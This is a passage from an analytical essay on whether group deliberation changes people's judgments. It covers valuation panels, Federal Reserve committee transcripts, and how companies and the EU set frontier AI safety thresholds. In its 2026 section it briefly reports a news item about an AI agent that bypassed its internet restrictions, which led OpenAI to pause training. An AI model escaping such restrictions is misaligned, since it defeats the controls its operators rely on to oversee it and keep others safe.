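- In the third, each group chose together by majority vote, provided that the result did not make any member unhappy.

People's choices changed between the first session and the second, when they started choosing for the community. The researchers found no such difference between the second and third sessions. When the groups chose together, their top priority was raising the river's ecology to the highest level, which had ranked fifth when people chose for themselves.

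This study comes closer than the other field studies to the test that the debate needs, and it suggests that people's role matters more than whether they decide as a group. But a study of 24 people could easily miss a real difference between the last two sessions. The second session also included discussion, so it does not show how the role alone would affect people's choices. The researchers could have tested this by asking half the participants to choose for the community before any discussion.

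Group discussion can leave most people's valuations unchanged when each person is still asked what they personally would pay, as in Kenyon and Hanley's study of floodplain restoration in Scotland, which Spash also reviews. Forty-four people said what they would pay for the project and discussed it in groups of five to seven. When asked individually afterwards, only 14 per cent wanted to change their amount.

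The researchers also convened a citizens' jury, a panel of residents who hear evidence and make recommendations. Its eleven members judged whether the project was a success and how to manage it, and economic criteria seemed unimportant to them. The contrast suggests that people's reasoning depends more on the question they face than on whether they discuss it, although the researchers recruited the jury differently from the other groups.

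Researchers on VALSE, a European project, ran citizens' juries and a willingness-to-pay survey on the same environmental change, hoping to test how group discussion affected what individuals would pay. According to Spash, they ultimately treated the two separately because the juries' open-ended conclusions were so far removed from the survey's fixed question. A jury that is free to reframe its question is the kind of group most likely to reason about something new, but it is also the hardest to compare with its members' separate answers, because the members were answering a different question.

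Perhaps for this reason, few studies ask a group what a good is worth to society. Most let people talk and then ask each of them for a private amount, as Bartkowski and Lienhoop (2016) note in *Beyond rationality, towards reasonableness*. They report that advocates of deliberation think anonymous questionnaires make people's answers too self-centred, while economists worry about double counting. If Ann would pay £10 to enjoy a river and £5 more because Bob enjoys it, and the total already includes Bob's own £10, adding Ann's extra £5 counts Bob's enjoyment twice.

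### What moderators allow people to say

Most panels have a moderator, who may decide which reasons count. In a study of goose conservation in Scotland, Macmillan and colleagues worried that participants might work out a "fair" donation instead of the most they would be willing to pay, and thought the moderator should discourage this. Economists need the maximum price for their calculations, but Sagoff expects citizens to reason by asking what share is fair. If participants in a panel run this way still thought as consumers after discussion, the reason could be that the moderator had steered them back to thinking that way.

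Lienhoop and MacMillan, who studied a proposed dam in an Icelandic wilderness, wanted moderators to discredit incorrect arguments. Even so, several participants decided, after a week to think it over, that no finite sum could make up for the loss. In a Nigerian study, Urama and Hodge surveyed the same people before and after five one-hour sessions about the damage that irrigation schemes can do. People's willingness to pay rose, and most of those who had refused on ethical grounds to name a price changed their minds. Spash points out that this was education, not free deliberation. The organisers had chosen the new premises that participants were given.

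Good organisation can also help people reason. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues scored the quality of political reasoning in 19 deliberative forums and found that it improved in the vast majority. It improved most where organisers had built the participants into a group with shared norms for discussion. Those organisers may have done other things well too, so comparing forums cannot show that group building alone caused the larger improvement. But the comparison suggests that a poor result from one badly run panel is weak evidence of what deliberation can do.

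Panels also depend on volunteers. Kenyon and Hanley wrote to 500 households to recruit their 44 participants. Comparing the same people before and after a discussion is still valid, but people who will give up an evening to talk about a floodplain may be unusually interested in other people's arguments, and people who didn't volunteer might have changed their minds less.

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) reports a project in which people judged street scenes alone and again after a structured discussion in small groups. In several cases, the discussion led them to reinterpret the criteria or notice different features of a scene. Such reinterpretation is a more direct sign of a changed standard than a new ranking is. For example, if a group decides that an "inclusive" street needs benches as well as ramps, its members are applying a different standard even though the word on the form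 is the same.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) reports that group ratings agreed with one another more than individual ratings did, and that agreement was consistently higher on aesthetics than on inclusivity. But groups can agree more without learning anything from discussion, because combining several people's ratings cancels out some of their individual differences. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.2, the averages of two groups of four would correlate at 0.5 without any discussion. The reports of reinterpreted criteria are therefore better evidence of a change in content than the rise in agreement.

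### What central bankers say and how they vote

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, meets repeatedly and makes binding decisions. Its participants are the governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of its regional banks, though only some of the presidents vote at each meeting. Transcripts record what each participant said before the vote.

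Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chairman. Greenspan proposed an interest rate and a "bias", a signal of the direction in which the committee was leaning. The original article put disagreement with his proposed rate at about 30 per cent, but Meade later corrected the figures:

| Members | What they responded to | Share who disagreed |
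|---|---|---|
| Non-voters | Proposed rate, in discussion | 19.3% |
| Voters | Proposed rate, in discussion | 11.8% |
| Non-voters | Proposed bias, in discussion | 20.3% |
| Voters | Proposed bias, in discussion | 19.1% |
| Voters | Rate and bias, in the official vote | 7.5% |

Voters disagreed aloud with the rate about 86 times but dissented only about 55 times. So at least a third of those disagreements did not lead to a dissenting vote, and the share is higher if some dissents were only about the bias. Meade mentions a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40 per cent in internal conference votes and 9 per cent in official decisions.

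When a member speaks, she says which rate she thinks is best. When she votes, she also has to decide whether her disagreement justifies a public split. Meade suggests several reasons she might decide it doesn't. The disagreement may be small, or she may fear that too many dissents would weaken the Federal Reserve. She may think the chairman deserves support because he has to defend the decision before Congress. She may also have spoken mainly to influence later meetings. The vote therefore involves a different question and standard from the discussion. This difference comes from the committee's public position rather than from her colleagues' arguments.

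Assuming that voters cared more about the rate than about the bias, Meade finds that the bias was important for achieving consensus. For instance, a member who wanted a higher rate might accept no change if the committee signalled that its next change was more likely to be an increase than a cut.

Voters disagreed with the proposed rate less often than non-voters did, which might mean having a vote makes people more cautious about what they say. But all the non-voters were regional presidents, while the voters included the governors, so voters and non-voters may simply have held different views. Comparing the same presidents in years when they voted and years when they didn't would be more informative.

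The members' spoken views may also differ from those they held before the meeting. A member who had already adjusted her opinion to Greenspan's proposal would count as agreeing with him. Unlike the valuation panels, the committee provides no private answers from before the discussion, and its members never consider interest rates as consumers, so the transcripts cannot test Sagoff's distinction between consumer and citizen.

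### Disagreeing about how the economy works

In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023, revised December 2025) examine why committee members disagreed. They read the transcripts of 268 meetings held between 1966 and 1990, before the Federal Reserve began publishing such records, and noted which policy each participant wanted and why.

The participants had the same staff forecasts, which explain little of their disagreement, while the reasons they gave explain far more. In particular, they disagreed about how strongly a change in interest rates would affect prices compared with output. Howes and colleagues found that, after allowing for participants' justifications and expectations, "hawks" and "doves" would respond to inflation and output in much the same way, although commentators often suppose that hawks care more about inflation and doves more about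 jobs. Much of their apparent disagreement about standards may therefore be a disagreement about premises, which evidence could in principle resolve. However, a participant who already wants lower rates has a motive to believe that they will do little harm.

The committee's decision moved almost one-for-one with the Chair's preference and much less with anyone else's. Members who dissented had less influence at later meetings, and Howes and colleagues think this may be a form of punishment. If so, it helps explain why members rarely voted against policies they had criticised. But members may dissent when their views are already moving away from their colleagues', in which case their influence would have fallen anyway.

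It is equally hard to tell how far the Chair dictated the result. A Chair would also appear to get his way nearly every time if he sounded out his colleagues beforehand and proposed only what they would accept. Meade faced the same problem with Greenspan, whose proposals the committee almost always adopted unchanged. If the real exchange of reasons took place before the meeting, the transcript would not include it.

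### When members learned that their words would be published

Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993, Greenspan revealed that the archives held transcripts of all these meetings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and to publish later ones after a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would make members reluctant to try out "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

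*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) used this episode to study how an audience affects a committee. A computer program sorted the words in the transcripts into topics and estimated how much of each speech was about each topic. After 1993, meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers.

The economy also changed in those years, and members might have spoken differently for that reason. The researchers therefore compared members with less and more experience of monetary policy. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more, while changes in the economy affect everyone's discussion. Suppose newer members went from citing 10 figures in a speech to 16, while experienced members went from 10 to 12. The researchers would attribute the extra 4 to publication. This method misses any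 effect publication had on all members equally, so it may understate the total effect.

When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. When the discussion turned to what the committee should do, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity made newer members prepare better but also more inclined to conform.

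They think the better preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity, because newer members gained influence over which topics their colleagues, especially Greenspan, discussed. That is good evidence that newer members brought useful premises to the meeting. It is weaker evidence that the committee made better decisions, since a member can set the topic of a discussion without changing its conclusion. The transcripts also don't show whether newer members came to agree with their colleagues or only stopped voicing disagreement.

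## How bodies with many stakeholders set AI safety thresholds

A safety threshold for advanced AI is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has to take a particular step, such as adding safeguards or withholding a model. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon until it has safeguards against that use. Companies have worked with governments, researchers and campaign groups on common rules about thresholds, but companies still choose most of the levels themselves. The Federal Open Market Committee, by contrast, votes on one interest rate for the whole country.

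### A common pledge with separate thresholds

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models. In the framework, the company would state when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. If it could not keep the risk below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies would take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

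The companies had agreed on what question to ask and what to do with the answer, but each kept its own standard. Two companies could therefore both honour the pledge even if one tolerated ten times as much risk as the other. Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng both welcomed the commitments, but Barnes called for international agreement on "red lines" and Zeng wanted thresholds that work together across companies. At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds (UK government, 2024). By February 2025, more organisations had joined the companies' pledge (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

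The companies' policies are similar in outline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers promise to test for dangerous capabilities, protect their models from theft, and halt development or deployment if their safeguards are insufficient. The reasons why a company chose its thresholds are harder to find. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* noted that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, so outsiders could see the level OpenAI had chosen but not the premises or the standard it had used to choose it.

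### Who wrote the European Code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The law is vague about what that means in practice, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Providers may sign it or comply in another way.

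The European Commission reports that more than 1,400 people from industry, universities, campaign groups, rightsholders and member states contributed to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They sent in over 1,600 written submissions and attended 40 workshops. But thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the text. Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

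Most of the 1,400 participants were consulted rather than deliberating as a jury does, because they did not have to reach a decision together. According to the European Commission, they could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks. The Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes how they also answered the drafters' questions through interactive polls. The experts who chaired the working groups were the ones who had to settle on a common text. In the first draft, which the European Commission (2024) published that November, they asked for more time for "consultation and deliberation – both externally and internally".

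So the Code had a very large audience but a small deliberating group, which makes it difficult to say how much influence any group of participants had. During the drafting, an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that AI providers made up only about 4 per cent of the stakeholders (which would be about 40 people in a plenary of 1,000). It argued that they should have a larger role because the Code was addressed to them and they understood the technology. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), however, concludes that industry significantly shaped the Code.

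Both could be right, because a group's share of the participants need not match its influence over the outcome. The providers had their own workshops with the drafters, and they could refuse to sign, as Meta announced it would. Campaign groups that disliked the text could only criticise it, whereas a provider could make the Code less useful by staying out. Providers were in a similar position to the villager who can block the restoration of a marsh until his neighbours offer him better terms.

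The nine safety experts published a joint statement with the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Speaking as "we", they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They also say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the obligations for systemic risk. The nine had to ask which rules the Act allowed, and presumably which ones providers would accept, while an expert writing a personal essay could have asked which rules would make AI safest. Their options were therefore narrower than those any of them could have considered alone, regardless of what they said in their meetings.

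The Act itself sets the one number that applies to everybody. It presumes that a model falls under the systemic-risk rules if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The nine experts warned that hundreds of models might soon pass that mark, and they asked the Commission to consider thresholds based on capabilities instead. Experts who took part in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about thresholds based on computation. Some liked them because outsiders can check them easily, while others thought companies could get round them. They widely agreed that computation alone should not settle whether a system's risk is unacceptable. The Act is consistent with this, since passing its threshold only brings a provider under the rules.

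### What changed between drafts

The experts published three drafts before the final Code, and these show which risks they kept and which they moved.

| Version | Date | Treatment of systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | Named six systemic risks |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Separated "systemic risks" from "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Left discrimination and privacy on an optional list |
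| Final text | July 2025 | Named four risks that every signatory must assess, and told signatories to look for others |

In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology objected to the optional list because the Act's own definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available models, objected instead to the list of compulsory risks. It argued in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the draft enshrined two of the most problematic categories of risk while weakening the transparency requirements.

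The final text names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Campaigners got part of what they wanted, because signatories may no longer leave discrimination out of this search. However, discrimination does not have the same status as the four named risks. Signatories must define levels of capability in advance for those four, but may use different criteria for other risks if such levels are unsuitable.

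Some in industry had also argued that outside assessment should be optional. The final text requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is at least about as safe as one already assessed.

The drafts are good evidence that the text changed after people objected to it, but weaker evidence about the drafters' reasoning. The nine experts could have found the campaigners' argument about the Act convincing, conceded to avoid a fight with the European Parliament, or planned from the start to fix the list in a later draft. The wording would be the same in each case, but only the first would show that an argument had given them a new premise.

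### What providers still decide for themselves

Samwald and colleagues call the levels of risk in the Code "tiers". A signatory must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and explain why its approach keeps risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss a capability and users can get around safeguards. But each signatory chooses its own tiers, so one provider might stop when a model can find unknown flaws in common software, and another only when a model can break into a well-defended company unaided.

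A provider may release the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. CSET admits that providers choose how much risk to accept, but argues that they can't adjust that amount to suit a particular release because they must define it beforehand. This seems too optimistic, because a signatory can confirm its framework as late as two weeks before it puts a model on the market and can update it afterwards. It must explain every change in a log and give the AI Office access within five business days. These rules make moving a threshold awkward but don't forbid it. A provider is much like Pettit's political party, which can break its March promise on taxes if it is willing to lose some credibility.

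Defining what is unacceptable "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept", according to a report on risk tiers by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025). Under the Code, those people work for the provider, although others bear much of the risk. The Code includes community consultations and interviews with lay people as ways for a provider to gather information about a risk. The provider may learn something from them about how its model affects people, but it doesn't have to let those people decide what is acceptable.

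The drafters had a practical reason to leave the levels open, because specialists do not agree on them either. In the Oxford survey, experts did not agree on what a company should do when its model crosses a threshold. To set a single level for everyone, the nine experts would also have had to make a decision about public risk that many Europeans would expect elected politicians to make.

The Commission said it would enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines from 2 August 2026, and Meta has to obey the Act whether or not it signs the Code. Fines can make a provider assess its models and keep to its own framework, but they don't make one provider's tiers as strict as another's. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only under limited conditions, which CSET regrets. A cautious company may therefore struggle to find out whether its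 rivals are as cautious.

### An invented panel decides whether to release a model

Inside a company, several people may have to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Consider a hypothetical panel of a biologist, a security engineer and a lawyer. The company's rule is to withhold the model if it has a dangerous capability *and* the safeguards against misuse are inadequate. Each member estimates the probability of each condition and votes yes on any claim she thinks is more likely true than not. She multiplies her two estimates to get the probability that both conditions hold, which assumes that they are independent.

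| Member | The capability is present | Safeguards are inadequate | Chance of both | Withhold release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | 90% (yes) | 30% (no) | 27% | No |
| Security engineer | 30% (no) | 90% (yes) | 27% | No |
| Lawyer | 80% (yes) | 80% (yes) | 64% | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | – | No |

This is a discursive dilemma, like the three judges' disagreement about the contract. If the panel votes on the two findings and applies the rule, the company withholds the model. If the members vote directly on release, they approve it two to one, even though majorities of the panel found the model dangerous and badly protected.

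Signatories must then explain in detail, in a report to the AI Office, why the risks are acceptable. The biologist would release the model because she trusts the safeguards, and the engineer would release it because he doubts the model has the capability, but neither reason has a majority. A panel that expects to justify its decision in writing therefore has some incentive to vote on the findings first, as Shockley recommends for environmental policy.

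The company might reply that nobody should release a model merely because disaster is less likely than not. If it adopts a stricter rule and withholds the model unless the chance of both problems is below 10 per cent, all three members vote to withhold it without changing their estimates, and the dilemma disappears. The safety margin in the Code could have this effect if companies take it seriously.

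A numerical threshold doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the company sets the limit at 40 per cent. The members' average estimate is 67 per cent for each finding, and multiplying the two averages gives 44 per cent, so the company withholds the model. If it instead averages the members' estimates of the probability that the model has both problems, it gets 39 per cent and releases the model. The panel has to choose a method before it knows anyone's estimates, or members will be tempted to pick the one that gives the result they want.

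Discussion might help more than either method. If the biologist has seen test results that the engineer hasn't, she could show them to him. If he then raised his estimate of the capability from 30 to 70 per cent, his estimate of the chance of both problems would rise to 63 per cent, and he would vote to withhold the model. The panel would have reached a different decision because of a new premise, while its rule and its concern for safety stayed the same.

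### What companies called for and what they did in 2026

Competition is another difficulty, because a company that withholds a model may doubt that its competitors would do the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

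In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed with the essay and pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

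Later that month, both companies signed an accord at the White House with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'*, described it as voluntary and not legally binding.

Anthropic might seem to have contradicted itself by weakening its own promise to pause and then asking everyone to slow down. But a company in an assurance game could sensibly do both. Suppose the outcomes are worth the following to a company with one rival, on an invented scale:

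| | Rival slows down | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 1 |
| Company carries on | 3 | 2 |

On these figures, the company does best by matching its rival, so it should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to slow down too. A policy of not pausing when a competitor is close behind suits a company that doubts its rivals will slow down, and an appeal for coordination is an attempt to remove that doubt.

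The doubt that all rivals will slow down grows with their number. If a company has four rivals, each independently 80 per cent likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is only 41 per cent. So it matters that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

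The same conduct could come from a prisoner's dilemma. If carrying on alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would carry on whatever its rival did. It would still prefer that everybody slow down, because that is worth 4 and everybody carrying on is worth 2, so it could write the same essay. Under a voluntary agreement, companies in an assurance game have reason to keep complying if they can see one another doing so, and outside evaluators and auditors might provide that reassurance. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would break the agreement unless somebody could punish them. The White House accord is too recent to show which game better describes the companies' situation.

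OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic looks like that of a player who cooperates if others do. But evaluators cost much less than a pause, and a promise doesn't show that OpenAI will follow through. Companies that compete year after year may also match one another for selfish reasons, as the pairs did in Cooper and Kagel's repeated games.

Some conduct in 2026 doesn't fit either game. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that in September OpenAI paused training and some other work on its most capable models without any promise from rivals to do the same. An AI agent that escapes its restrictions endangers the company that runs it, so a pause may be worthwhile whatever competitors do. The assurance game better describes risks that fall mostly on other people.

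Anthropic had also signed the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Its 2026 policy is in tension with that pledge, but whether it breaks the pledge depends partly on the thresholds, which Anthropic defines. A company that considers its rivals may also go from asking whether a risk is acceptable to asking whether it is acceptable when a rival is about to create it anyway. The Code allows some comparisons of this kind. For example, a signatory doesn't have to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

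None of this rules out Sagoff's account. In his essay, Amodei wrote about what "we" must do, meaning an industry and its governments. When his company decides on a release, it has to ask what it should do on its own, taking its rivals' behavior as given. Sagoff could say that Amodei writes as a citizen but competes more like a consumer. Even if the payoffs in the table are correct, he might still be applying different standards in the two roles.

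A cleaner test would be a safety measure that, like saving the orchid bog, doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Outside evaluators come fairly close, because they can find dangers in Anthropic's models regardless of what OpenAI does. Anthropic both recommended and adopted them, so this case doesn't show the gap between recommendations and conduct that would have supported Sagoff. But Sagoff doesn't claim that people's two roles always conflict. A company may also make public appeals to impress regulators or slow its rivals, in which case its statements are weak evidence of how it reasons in either role.

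### Records of threshold decisions

The bodies that set AI thresholds leave an uneven trail for anyone who wants to know what they reasoned about.

| Record | Who can see it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the Code | Everyone | Which options the drafters kept or dropped |
| Positions of individual participants | Everyone, if the participants published them | What some participants wanted |
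| Minutes of the drafters' workshops with providers | Participants in the plenary | Which arguments providers used |
| Providers' accounts of how they decided to release a model | The AI Office | Whether outsiders' advice affected the decision |
| Minutes of the drafters' own discussions | Apparently not public | Which arguments changed the text |
| Drafters' private ratings before and after discussion | Apparently none | Whether discussion changed anyone's mind |

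The private ratings would be the easiest to add. Each drafter could have spent ten minutes rating the proposed risks before the first meeting and again after the last. Researchers can compare the third draft with the final text, but without private ratings they cannot tell how the nine experts' text differs from what each would have written alone.

### Novices vote on a job-scoring system

In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) did collect private votes. They asked people with no expertise in AI, 31 in eight groups and 12 working alone, whether Austria's employment agency should use an algorithm that scores job-seekers' chances of finding work. A company had built the system for the agency, which never deployed it.

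Participants first read a mock newspaper article with arguments for and against the algorithm, then voted yes or no. They could then consult 36 short explanations of how it worked and who would use it, and they answered questions about a fictional job-seeker. The groups had ten minutes to reach a joint decision, and everyone voted again. Group members cast both individual votes in secret. They were answering a public question from the start, so a switch from thinking as consumers to thinking as citizens can't explain any change between the votes.

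| Group | Private "yes" votes before | Joint decision | Private "yes" votes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 4 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| B | 3 of 4 | No | 0 of 4 |
| C | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| E | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| F | 4 of 5 | No | 3 of 5 |
| G | 2 of 4 | No | 1 of 4 |
| H | 0 of 5 | No | 0 of 5 |
| All | 10 of 31 | – | 11 of 31 |

Three of the eight groups decided against the majority of their members' first votes. Of the 31 people, 11 changed their votes, though three of them moved away from their group's decision. The total number in favour rose only from 10 to 11, so a researcher who compared only these totals would have concluded that discussion made almost no difference.

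Group B is the best example of members learning from one another. Three of its four members started out in favour, partly because the system might relieve overworked staff. One of them then read how the algorithm weighted people's characteristics, and told the others that it favoured men over women and counted caring duties only against women. Another called these "strong arguments". All four voted no afterwards. They had a new premise and had begun to judge the system on fairness as well as usefulness.

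Two of the 12 people who worked alone also went from yes to no after reading the explanations, so the change doesn't require a group. That is a smaller share than the 11 of 31 in groups, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers didn't assign people to the two conditions at random. Those who worked alone did better on the questions about the job-seeker and often calculated his exact score, which no group did.

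Group D began by asking whether the agency should use the system, then argued about whether facts such as years of schooling can fairly represent a person at all. One member thought such facts gave counsellors an objective starting point, while another denied that they were ever neutral. The group ran out of time and settled the matter by majority vote. If it had been drafting a threshold, this argument would have been more useful to later readers than the vote, because the same issue would come up with the next system.

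Group A's decision looks less like persuasion. Three of its four members had opposed the system. During the discussion, one of them said that AI was coming whether they liked it or not. Another voted yes "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution". A third reported still leaning towards no. All of them then voted yes in private as well. Schmude and colleagues hesitate to call this groupthink, the tendency to put harmony ahead of criticism, because the members openly admitted their doubts. But, as in Murphy's valuation groups, the second private votes may partly reflect loyalty to the group. Asking people again a few weeks later would be a better test.

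Group F, five job-seekers, jointly decided no, although four of them had privately voted yes beforehand and three still did afterwards. They had trouble with the explanations and did not work on them together, so the decision may owe more to a poor discussion than to a good argument. They were also the people the system would have scored.

How much Group F's joint decision should count depends on how the public's view of AI is defined. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose that powerful institutions and AI systems should follow "the will of humanity", which they define as the set of every individual's considered preferences. They considered restricting it to the results of collective deliberation but decided against it. They concede that somebody still has to choose a rule for combining those preferences into one decision, and they don't say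 which rule. On their definition, Group F's will consists of three votes for the algorithm and two against, even though the group jointly rejected it. An employment agency that had asked these five people for advice would have to choose whether to follow their individual votes or their joint decision.
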